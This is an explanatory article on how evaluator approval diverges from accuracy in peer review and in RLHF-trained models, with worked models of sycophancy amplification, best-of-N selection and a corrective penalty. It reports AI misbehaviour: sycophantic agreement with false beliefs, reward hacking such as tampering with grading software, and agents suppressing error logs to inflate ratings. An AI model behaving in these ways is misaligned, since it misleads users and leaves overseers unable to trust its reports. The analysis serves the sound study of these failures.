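# How evaluator feedback steers AI outputs toward what evaluators prefer

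## How feedback from an evaluator shapes work

Feedback changes much written work before it reaches readers. Scientists revise papers to satisfy referees, the experts who judge manuscripts for a journal, and companies train AI systems to give answers that people rate highly. In both settings, an *evaluator* judges the work. The evaluator may be a referee, a paid rater, a user or another AI model, and gives or withholds *approval*, meaning a score, a preference or a verdict. *Accuracy* means correctness by a standard independent of the evaluator's verdict.

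Suppose a doctor finds in hospital records that patients who took a certain drug relapsed less often than patients who did not, and reports exactly that. A referee finds the claim timid and asks for a stronger one, that the drug prevents relapse. The doctor can comply in ways that make the paper better, worse, or neither. If the doctor has an unreported analysis that compares only patients of similar age and severity and still shows the difference, adding it and strengthening the claim improves the paper. If healthier patients were more likely to get the drug, the stronger claim is false and the paper is worse. If the doctor only moves the finding to the top of the abstract and deletes two uses of "perhaps", a careful reader will believe what they would have believed anyway.

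Approval and accuracy can each go up or down, which gives four combinations:

| | Approval rises | Approval falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy rises** | The doctor adds the missing analysis, which persuades the referee | The doctor corrects an error in the data and reports a smaller effect, and the referee loses interest |
| **Accuracy falls** | The doctor claims prevention on data that cannot support it, and the referee likes the result | The doctor claims a cure, and the referee objects |

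Authors have little reason to send back a revision they expect the referee to dislike, so most revisions will aim for the referee's approval. A revision can win that approval whether it made the work more or less accurate, so approval alone does not show which happened.

Approval can also change while accuracy stays about the same. Barnett's *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* analyzed more than 37,000 reviews from four journals that publish their reviews and every version of each article. Among reviewers who had asked for a citation to their own work, the odds of approving a revised article were 3.5 times as high if the authors had added one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 6.1). Some of those citations surely belonged in the article. One of the study's reviewers also objected that authors who refuse a citation may have refused other requests too, which would be a better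 reason to withhold approval.

Referees can also push authors towards caution. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, a study of reports to an American funder of medical research, looked at spin, which is presentation that makes results look better than they are. Reviewers commented on spin in 55 reports, and authors addressed those comments in 47 of them. *No time for that now!*, a study of peer review during the Covid-19 pandemic, describes referees who asked authors to weaken their conclusions or discuss the limits of their work, when they would normally have demanded more data. An author who complied would probably end up with a more accurate paper.

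### Selection, revision and two kinds of loop

An evaluator can influence work without editing it, through selection or revision. In *selection*, the evaluator picks among finished works, as when an editor accepts one manuscript out of ten. In *revision*, the author changes the work in response to the evaluator's comments. Selection can only promote what someone has already written, so a journal that prefers bold claims gets them only if some authors have already made them, whereas comments can lead an author to write something they would never have written unprompted. The author can also learn from comments about errors in the work and about the evaluator's tastes, and is free to act on either. Peer review combines selection and revision, since authors revise in response to referees' comments, knowing that an editor will decide whether to accept the work.

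A *revision loop* is a repeated cycle in which an evaluator comments on a piece of work and the author changes it in response. The whole loop can run within one document. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) set one up with college application essays. One copy of a language model scored an essay and suggested changes, another copy rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. The model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves, did not change. Any information the writer gained about the evaluator's preferences was therefore only in the text of the exchange, and it would not have carried over to a new essay in a fresh session.

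The loop can also run across training, where the evaluator's verdicts change the model's parameters and so carry over into later conversations. If flattering answers to questions about poetry did well in training, the model may also flatter a user who asks about a tax return, though no evaluator has seen that conversation. The closest human parallel is a scientist who picks up a habit of overclaiming over years of review and brings it to the first draft of the next paper. The details of how AI companies train on approval matter a good deal because a loop across training can give the model a general disposition, whereas a loop within a document can spoil only that document.

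### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The main method of this kind is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well under a reward learned from human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model, and optimising the language model against that reward model. RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions.

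**Comparisons.** The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater marks the better one. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters compare answers because the scores people assign directly tend to be inconsistent. The technique predates chatbots. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of short stretches of behaviour to train systems on Atari games and simulated robots.

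**The reward model.** Human judgement is too expensive to consult on every answer during training. So developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on the comparisons, until it can predict which output people would prefer. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers $y$ to a rival answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

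$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions best fit the raters' choices. The formula has no term for whether $y$ is true, so accuracy affects the reward only to the extent that raters notice and prefer it.

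**Optimisation with a penalty.** The original model now practises: it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called Proximal Policy Optimization) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this could carry the model a long way from sensible prose, so developers charge it for straying. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

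$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A large $\beta$ means there is little penalty for moving away. Adjusting $\beta$ is one way to set the *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a process selects or trains outputs for approval.

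In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Suppose a user's question reveals a mistaken belief about the answer. The starting model corrects the user 70% of the time and agrees 30% of the time, and the reward model gives a correction one point and agreement two. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model agrees 54% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$, it agrees 90% of the time. If the two scores are swapped, the same training reduces agreement from 30% to 14% with $\beta = 1$ and to 2% with $\beta = 3$.

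The pressure therefore amplifies whatever the reward favours among the things the model was already inclined to write. Shapira and colleagues measured which answers publicly available reward models favour when a user holds a wrong belief. They attached such beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, a substantial minority on which training would reinforce the error.

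Real training only approximates the formula, and it can run for more than one round. Developers can collect fresh comparisons of the updated model's answers, refine the reward model and train again. This lets raters penalise tricks that the old reward model missed, but only those they can detect.

### Best-of-N and the LLM judge

A reward model is useful even without further training. In *best-of-N*, the model draws N answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for what the evaluator prefers. If the model in the example agrees with the user 30% of the time, and agreement always outscores correction, then the best of four answers agrees 76% of the time and the best of sixteen more than 99% of the time, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Shapira and colleagues treat best-of-N and RLHF as two versions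 of one operation, since in the idealised case both shift probability among answers that the starting model could already give. On this view, RLHF is also a way of selecting among the model's answers, but it makes the selection permanent by training the model.

An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to score or criticise outputs in place of a person. A reward model is fitted to human comparisons and returns a number, whereas an LLM judge follows written instructions and can return comments as well as a score, so developers can use it to revise outputs as easily as to select among them. In the essay loop that Pan and colleagues built, the judge and the writer had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. The judge scored each of these from 1 to 10, gave an overall score and explained what to improve.

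### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Writers on AI use two distinct terms for cases where the answer people approve of is not the accurate one. One is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a person's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Some writers also use the word for approval-seeking that involves no factual error, such as undeserved praise for a poem. Shapira and colleagues keep to the narrow sense and exclude mistakes that a model would make without any hint of the user's view, such as getting a date wrong for everyone. To find sycophancy, a researcher has to ask the question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and see whether the answer changes.

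*Reward hacking* occurs when a measured score rises but what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. The term covers any cause of that gap. A model can raise its score by padding an answer with confident filler or by tampering with the software that grades a programming task, and neither involves agreeing with anyone, as sycophancy does. Sycophancy can also arise without reward hacking, since a model may pick up some of it from the human writing it learned from, before any reward is applied. The two overlap when a reward meant to track helpfulness favors agreement and training then produces more of it. If the developers wanted only contented users, though, this would not be reward hacking.

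The phrase "what the score was meant to measure" also leaves open which standard to use. Pan and colleagues define reward hacking as a gap between the LLM judge's marks and the marks that human annotators give using the same rubric. This is sensible for personal essays, which have no answer key. But the standard is then a second evaluator's approval, so such results are only indirect evidence about accuracy.

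### Why the steering can go unnoticed

Feedback can have this effect without anyone intending it. The referee who asks for a stronger claim may well believe it, and the doctor who supplies one may be persuaded by the referee's confidence. A rater with a few minutes per comparison has no time to look anything up and picks the answer that sounds more confident, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise its score.

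Ordinary quality control does not reliably catch the problem either, because it usually tracks the evaluator's own score. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, distinguishes two easily confused faults, *overfitting* and *over-optimisation*. An overfitted model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, so engineers can detect the fault by holding some examples back. An over-optimised model gets better at earning high scores from the reward model, even on held-back examples, while those scores stop matching what users need. Holding examples back does not reveal this fault, because the same reward model scores them. Lambert describes the typical training run as one that looks healthy, with the reward still climbing after separate tests of quality have peaked and begun to fall. Separate tests can also miss a problem they don't measure, as happened with the GPT-4o update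 that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it validated nearly anything users told it. Peer review has a similar limitation, since a journal's editors know at once whether the referee was satisfied but may wait years for a replication that shows whether the referee was right.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The evidence on how often evaluators' approval diverges from accuracy is uneven. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out exactly when rewarding approval lowers accuracy, but they need measurements to find out whether actual raters and reward models meet those conditions. With scientific papers, they can compare the submitted manuscript with the published one and count the changes, but they rarely have a version of the same paper that skipped review, so they cannot be certain which changes the referees caused. Surveys can show whether authors made changes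 they believed to be wrong, which comparing texts cannot, but the answers depend on memory and can be biased by a grudge against a referee. Studies of what evaluators reward, including Barnett's, are good at identifying what correlates with approval but much weaker at identifying what causes it.

Experiments on AI systems provide stronger evidence about causes. A researcher can train two copies of one model, reward only one of them for approval, and check both against an answer key, which is impossible with human scientists. But the answer key limits these experiments to questions with known answers, and the models soon become outdated. The essay loops of 2024 used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Records from deployed systems supply the real users and scale that experiments lack, but they seldom include a comparison group, and the company under scrutiny often decides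 what to disclose. Trials of remedies can also test what causes errors. If developers tie approval more closely to accuracy, leave the rest of the training unchanged, and the errors become rarer, then the gap between approval and accuracy was probably causing them.

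## Theory: when rewarding approval lowers accuracy

Economists studied this problem in firms long before chatbots existed. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled a worker who investigates something for a manager and earns more if the manager thinks well of the result. Without this bonus, the worker has little reason to make an effort, but the firm can base it only on the manager's opinion. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model using a manager who wants to know a number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and already has a rough estimate. The worker can get a better estimate by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the manager can only compare the two estimates and pay the worker according to how close they are.

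This scheme is reasonable because both estimates track the same truth. A worker who investigates carefully will usually come closer to the manager's estimate than one who guesses. But the scheme becomes a problem when the worker has some idea of what the manager thinks.

### A worker with a hint

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage a hint can do. Let the true value $X$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The worker observes $s = X + e$, and the manager's finding is $m = X + u$. The worker also gets a noisy hint of that finding, $h = m + v$. The errors $e$, $u$ and $v$ are independent, each with variance 1.

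Without the hint, the worker's best estimate of the truth is $0.5s$. This is also the best guess at the manager's finding, because the worker knows nothing about the manager's error, so reporting honestly earns the highest expected pay. Investigating also raises expected pay, because it reduces the expected squared distance from the manager's finding from 2.0 to 1.5.

With the hint, the best estimate of the truth differs from the best guess at the manager's finding. The best estimate of the truth is $0.4s + 0.2h$, which gives the hint less weight than $s$ because the hint contains two errors, the manager's and its own. The best guess at the manager's finding is $0.2s + 0.6h$.

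| Report | Mean squared distance from the manager | Mean squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, without the hint: $0.5s$ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest, with the hint: $0.4s + 0.2h$ | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Matching the manager: $0.2s + 0.6h$ | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A worker paid for closeness to the manager will choose the last row, which reduces the distance from the manager from 1.0 to 0.6 but doubles the error against the truth from 0.4 to 0.8. An honest worker would have used the hint to improve the estimate, but under this pay scheme the hint makes the report less accurate than it would have been without it.

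A manager who understands all this can correct for it only slightly. The manager knows $m$ and can subtract the part of the report that echoes it. The remainder mixes the worker's observation with the hint's own error, and in the matching report that error has three times the weight of the observation. A manager working alone has an expected squared error of 0.5. An honest report would reduce this to 0.36, but the matching report reduces it only to 0.48, so even a manager who understands the problem loses most of the benefit of employing someone.

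The hint also weakens the incentive to work. A worker who reports two-thirds of the hint without investigating gets within 0.67 of the manager, compared with 0.60 for one who investigates. Effort therefore reduces the distance by only 0.07 with the hint, compared with 0.5 without it.

If the hint is perfect, the worker simply repeats the manager's own finding, and the squared error against the truth rises to 1.0, the same as if the worker always reported zero. A referee who spells out the conclusion a paper should reach gives its authors a nearly perfect hint.

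Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether, accepting less effort to keep the worker honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that the firm has to choose, showing that optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, can secure both full effort and truthful reports.

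A contract with this property is possible in the example above. Suppose the worker must report $s$ and $h$ separately, and the firm computes $0.2s + 0.6h$ and pays the worker more the closer that figure is to $m$. The worker then gains nothing by misstating either number, and the manager receives $s$ undistorted. But the firm has to know how reliable each source is, and the worker has to be able to separate them. Neither is likely when an author revises a paper or a rater reads a finished answer, because evidence and deference are mixed in the same paragraph. So the objection shows that paying for approval need not lower accuracy, but it offers little help when the evaluator sees only the blended result.

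### How training changes a behaviour

A user who writes "I think the answer is Sydney" reveals in the question which answer they believe. Training makes any kind of answer more likely if it has scored well, so the model doesn't need to work out what its rater believes. Shapira and colleagues calculated how much this reinforcement changes a given behaviour in the idealised version of RLHF.

Let $g(y)$ measure some feature of an answer $y$. For sycophancy, $g$ is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal solution described earlier multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers. The average of $g$ after training is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the average before training gives

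$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if answers with the feature tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$ than answers without it. Since $Z$ is always positive, training makes the feature more common if the covariance is positive and rarer if it is negative.

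The derivation also applies to properties other than flattery. If $g$ marks correct answers, the formula shows that rewarding approval lowers accuracy exactly when, among the answers the starting model would have given, the correct ones have less exponential reward, on average, than the incorrect ones. A reward can contain many errors without lowering accuracy, provided the errors don't systematically favour wrong answers.

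When an answer either agrees or corrects, the formula simplifies. Let $p$ be the starting model's rate of agreement, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. The rate then changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score half a point more than correcting ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means raters mildly prefer the agreeing answer, choosing it in 62% of comparisons. Only differences in reward matter, so correcting answers can score 0 and agreeing answers 0.5. At $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is 1.65, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 1.19. Agreement rises by $0.21 \times 0.65 / 1.19$, or about 0.11, to 41%. At $\beta = 4$, it rises to 76%.

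| Reward for agreeing minus reward for correcting | Agreement at the start | At $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 30% | 41% | 76% |
| −0.5 | 30% | 21% | 5% |

In the lower row, where the tilt is reversed, the same pressure nearly eliminates sycophancy. Weakening the pressure would therefore protect accuracy in the upper row's case but reduce it in the lower row's.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the starting model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and close to zero when it nearly always does one or the other. With the same half-point gap, a model that starts out agreeing 2% of the time goes to 3% at $\beta = 1$ and 13% at $\beta = 4$. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model is largely protected when it is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, and exposed on questions where it was already unsure.

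### Averages and extremes

Under weak pressure, developers can predict which way training will push without calculating exponentials, because $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$ and the change is close to $\beta$ times the covariance between $g$ and the reward itself. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this reduces to the *mean-gap condition*: agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. In the example, the approximation gives a rise of 10.5 percentage points at $\beta = 1$, while the exact figure is 11.4.

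Under strong pressure, average reward can be a poor guide to how the model will change, because the exponential weights the highest scores so heavily that a few exceptional answers can outweigh many ordinary ones. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example in which rare, very high-scoring corrections reverse an initial drift towards agreement. The reverse case, in which an initial drift towards correction turns into agreement, is more worrying. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually persuasive, score 5. The average reward is 1 for correcting and only 0.25 for agreeing. A model that starts at 30% agreement falls to 27% at $\beta = 0.3$, as the averages predict, but at $\beta = 1$ it agrees 57% of the time. A developer who found a lightly trained version more honest than the original would therefore be wrong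 to expect the same of the final version.

Best-of-N depends on extremes in a similar way. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. An answer wins if all $N-1$ rivals score lower, which happens with probability $U^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ draws could be the winner. The change in the behaviour is therefore

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\,U^{N-1})$$

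This has the same form as the RLHF result, with a power of the answer's rank in place of the exponential of its reward. If no answers tie, it also describes real best-of-N exactly. As $N$ grows, only the very top of the ranking matters. Suppose 30% of all answers agree with the user, but half of the top-scoring tenth do, spread evenly through it. With $N = 50$, the selected answer comes from the top tenth more than 99% of the time, so about half of the selected answers agree.

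### From raters' choices to a reward gap

In RLHF, the gap in reward comes from the comparisons that raters made. Shapira and colleagues trace it to *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Comparing two answers that both agree with the user can show which is clearer or friendlier, but not whether raters value agreement over correction.

The measure of labeller bias is the average of the log-odds $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ over all mixed pairs, where $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and there are enough of them to learn it perfectly, this average equals the gap in mean reward (agreeing minus correcting), because in that model the log-odds for any pair is the difference between its two rewards.

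Reward is measured in log-odds, so it depends on how lopsided each comparison is as well as on which side gets more votes. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because the fawning answer's near-certain losses lower the average more than the narrow wins raise it. Under weak pressure, training on these votes would make the model less sycophantic, even though most votes went to agreement.

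Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer example in which the labeller bias is positive (0.316) but the fitted reward gap is slightly negative (−0.066). They also prove a limit on how much the misfit can lower the gap. If all the probabilities involved, both actual and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, then the gap is at least the labeller bias minus $\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a labeller bias of 0.5, an average error of two percentage points guarantees a gap of about 0.28 or more, but an average error of five points does not guarantee a positive gap.

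### What the reward models favoured

Whether the conditions hold in practice has to be measured. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored agreeing answers higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The models ranged from about 0.4 billion to about 7 billion parameters, and the share was similar for all three. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer ("Are you sure?") than when the user only suggested an answer.

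Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap in mean reward and applied best-of-N to a different language model, using the same reward model to score its answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts tilted towards agreement and less sycophantic on prompts tilted towards correction.

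The theory guarantees this only for weak pressure, but the average gap still predicted the direction as the pressure increased. The same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the winners, so the test confirms the step from reward to behaviour but does not test the earlier step from human preferences to reward. The paper also finds that a public model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. This fits the theory, but because the authors did not train the model, the comparison can't show that the tilt they measured caused the increase.

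The 30 to 40% figure also has weaknesses. To get enough answers of each type, the researchers instructed a model either to support the user's stance or to put factual accuracy first. Those instructions probably changed the tone as well as the content, and the researchers acknowledge that a reward model might score the supportive answers higher for their more encouraging style. They did not control for length or positive wording. In one of the prompts reproduced in the paper, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models trained on private data, and these models may be more or less biased towards agreeing with the user.

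Taken at face value, the figure also means that the reward favoured correction, or was neutral, on most prompts. The effect on the overall agreement rate depends on the sizes of the gaps. Suppose 35% of prompts have a gap of +0.5, the other 65% have a gap of −0.5, and the model starts at 30% agreement on all of them. At $\beta = 4$ the average is still 30%, but agreement has risen to 76% on the first group and fallen to 5% on the second. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would see no change, even though users with misconceptions in the first group got much worse answers.

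### Why raters might favour agreement

The theory takes raters' preferences as given. Other work, including an analysis of preference data by Sharma and colleagues (2024), suggests that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A rater may find agreement kinder or more supportive even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and give a correction a lower rating because it seems wrong.

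Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions explain much of the bias, it should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a correction then contradicts the person judging it. In an invented example, people who hold a misconception prefer the answer that agrees with it 82% of the time, and people who don't hold it prefer that answer 27% of the time. If 40% of people hold the misconception, independent raters will choose the agreeing answer in 49% of comparisons, which is almost no tilt. If the people who wrote the prompts hold it and do the rating, they will choose that answer in 82%. With these figures, the developer could remove nearly all the bias by changing who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the conjecture, but it deserves a test because chatbot users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts.

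Sycophancy can also arise when evaluators neither prefer nor reward agreement itself. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models an evaluator who is more likely to check surprising answers than confirming ones. Older economic models of advisers who care about their reputation assumed that the truth was equally likely to come out whatever the adviser reported. Sycophancy can arise in the 2026 model because the chance of a check depends on the answer.

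In a simplified case, an adviser is 80% sure that a client is wrong and wants to avoid being caught in an error. The client checks 80% of the answers that are surprising and 10% of those that aren't. Correcting the client therefore carries a 16% chance of being caught in an error (20% × 80%), while agreeing carries an 8% chance (80% × 10%). Agreeing is safer even though the client is probably wrong. The adviser would have to be about 89% sure before a correction became the safer choice, but only more than 50% sure if the client checked both kinds of answer equally often.

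The result is fragile, at least in this version, because it counts only penalties. If the adviser's reward for a report confirmed by a check were even a seventh of the penalty for an exposed error, correcting the client would be the better choice. An evaluator who can't check everything can still reduce the incentive to agree by rewarding surprising answers that turn out to be right or by checking some of the welcome ones.

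### A penalty for agreement

If developers can't get better ratings, they can adjust the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues require that the trained model agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Many models would meet this requirement, including the starting model, but reverting to that one would lose everything else that training achieved. So they look for the model that meets the requirement and is closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced.

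There is a single solution. It amounts to running ordinary RLHF after subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. With the penalty in place, the average exponential reward of agreeing answers shrinks from $m_1$ to $e^{-\beta\lambda}m_1$. The rate of agreement stays where it started if this equals $m_0$, which gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

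If the formula gives a negative number, training was already reducing agreement and the penalty is zero. In the example with a half-point gap, the penalty is 0.5 at every value of $\beta$, and it brings agreement back from 41% or 76% to 30%. The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing answers to the same prompt by the same amount, so a clear one still scores higher than a muddled one, and the ranking among corrections doesn't change. The other benefits of training therefore largely remain.

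The guarantee is modest, because a model that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time before training still does so just as often afterwards. When scores are uneven, the right penalty also depends on the pressure $\beta$. In the earlier case, where a few agreeing answers are extremely persuasive, the right penalty is zero at $\beta = 0.3$ and about 1.1 at $\beta = 1$.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes too much computation at scale, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which controls only the average rate of agreement. In the mixed case above, agreement rose sharply on a third of prompts and fell sharply on the rest, so the average hardly moved. The single penalty would therefore be close to zero and would not correct the increase on that third.

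The hardest requirement to meet in practice is that a person or program must recognise during training that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. Users often imply their views instead of stating them, and an answer can endorse a view by omission. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in a training run, although an earlier experiment by other researchers found that a penalty of this general form reduces sycophancy under best-of-N.

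Their theory also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. It therefore leaves out over-optimisation, which they accept could change the amplification they predict.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

So far, the evaluator could read the whole answer. In much of the work that AI systems now do, an agent changes files, runs programs and sends messages, and the evaluator sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF under this condition, which it calls partial observability. To isolate its effect, the paper assumes an evaluator who is otherwise close to ideal, with stable values, the competence to judge whatever is visible, and the knowledge that some of the agent's work is hidden.

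Let $s$ be everything that happened on a job, $G(s)$ its true worth, and $O(s)$ the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator considers which full histories $s'$ could lie behind that view, gives each a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$, and judges the job by its expected worth:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

Even with unlimited data, a reward model trained on this evaluator's choices learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, so the agent learns to make good histories seem likely to the evaluator. Often, but not always, the easiest way to do this is to make those histories happen.

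Suppose an agent repairs software and succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1. A failure that shows up in the log is worth 0, because someone will deal with it. A failure with its error messages suppressed is worth −0.25, because nobody will notice it until it does harm. The evaluator reads only the log and believes that a clean log means success 80% of the time. The evaluator therefore values a clean log at $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.75$.

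| What the agent does | True average worth | Average worth to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves error messages visible | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Suppresses them | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Training on this evaluator's approval favours suppressing errors, and making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't help much. An evaluator who knew that the agent hid its errors would correctly believe that a clean log means success 60% of the time, and would value it at 0.50. Suppression would still score higher than leaving errors visible, which would earn only 0.30 on average, because suspicion of clean logs also lowers the score of an honest agent's successes.

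Lang and colleagues prove that something like this must happen whenever the two goals conflict. However the agent works, the evaluator's average estimate minus the true average equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. When the agent suppresses errors, the evaluator overrates the 40% of jobs that are hidden failures by 1.00 each and underrates the 60% that are successes by 0.25 each. The gap is therefore 0.40 minus 0.15, or 0.25, which matches the difference between the estimated average of 0.75 and the true average of 0.50.

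The agent that is truly best may differ from the agent the evaluator rates highest. If neither is best by both standards, the second has a higher estimated worth and a lower true worth than the first. The estimate minus the true worth is therefore greater for the second agent, so overestimation must be higher, underestimation must be lower, or both.

The paper calls the harmful rise in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. "Deceptive" refers to the effect on the evaluator, whether or not the agent intends it. A fall in underestimation is usually welcome, since the evaluator can now recognise good work it previously missed. The paper calls it *overjustification* when the agent gives up real value to achieve that fall. If the repair agent spent so long documenting its successes that each repair was worth only 0.9, but the evaluator could then see all of that 0.9 instead of guessing 0.75, training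 would favour the documentation even where nobody needed it.

The same reasoning gives a testable prediction for answers that are simply right or wrong. If training raises the share of answers an evaluator accepts while the share that are correct stays the same, the evaluator must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both.

Lang and colleagues also asked whether developers could correct for the missing information. If developers knew exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, they could try to work backwards from the evaluator's choices to the true worth of each history. This sometimes succeeds, especially if the worth of a job is the sum of the worth of its steps, because there are then fewer possibilities to distinguish. Usually some ambiguity remains. In the repair example, if developers know that the evaluator takes a clean log to mean success 80% of the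 time, they can learn from the evaluator's choices only that a clean log is worth 0.75 more than a log that shows a failure. If a visible failure is worth 0, a success could be worth 1 and a hidden failure −0.25, or a success could be worth 0.9 and a hidden failure +0.15. In the second case, hiding the error would be better than showing it. More comparisons between logs could not settle which is true, but if the evaluator could directly confirm success on a single type of job, that would fix the value of a success, and developers could then calculate the value of a hidden failure.

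## What comparisons of manuscripts before and after review show

A referee also sees only the manuscript, not the laboratory, the patients or the analyses that the authors tried and dropped, so authors can win approval by improving either the research or their account of it. To find out what authors change, researchers compare versions of the same paper from before and after review. The earlier version is either the submitted manuscript, if the journal releases it, or a *preprint*, a draft that authors post publicly, usually before a journal has reviewed it.

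### How much the text changes

In *A Synthesis of Studies on Changes Manuscripts Underwent*, Malički, Jerončić and colleagues collected 25 such comparisons from 1990 to 2021. Most were small, with a median of 59 pairs of versions, and 18 dealt with health research. The two versions were usually very similar. The largest changes were in the introductions and discussions, while the main methods and findings rarely changed.

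By 2025 the collection had grown to 67 comparisons with a median of 113 pairs. Malički, Jerončić and colleagues combined their figures in *Differences Between Manuscript Versions* using meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies. Titles, author lists, declarations of conflicts of interest and numerical results changed most often, and conclusions least often. These figures count how often something changed, however slightly, and include changes that may not affect the conclusion, such as a corrected percentage. The team found its studies through earlier reviews, conference programmes and citations instead of a systematic database search, and 43 of the 67 covered only health research, so the pattern may not hold in other fields.

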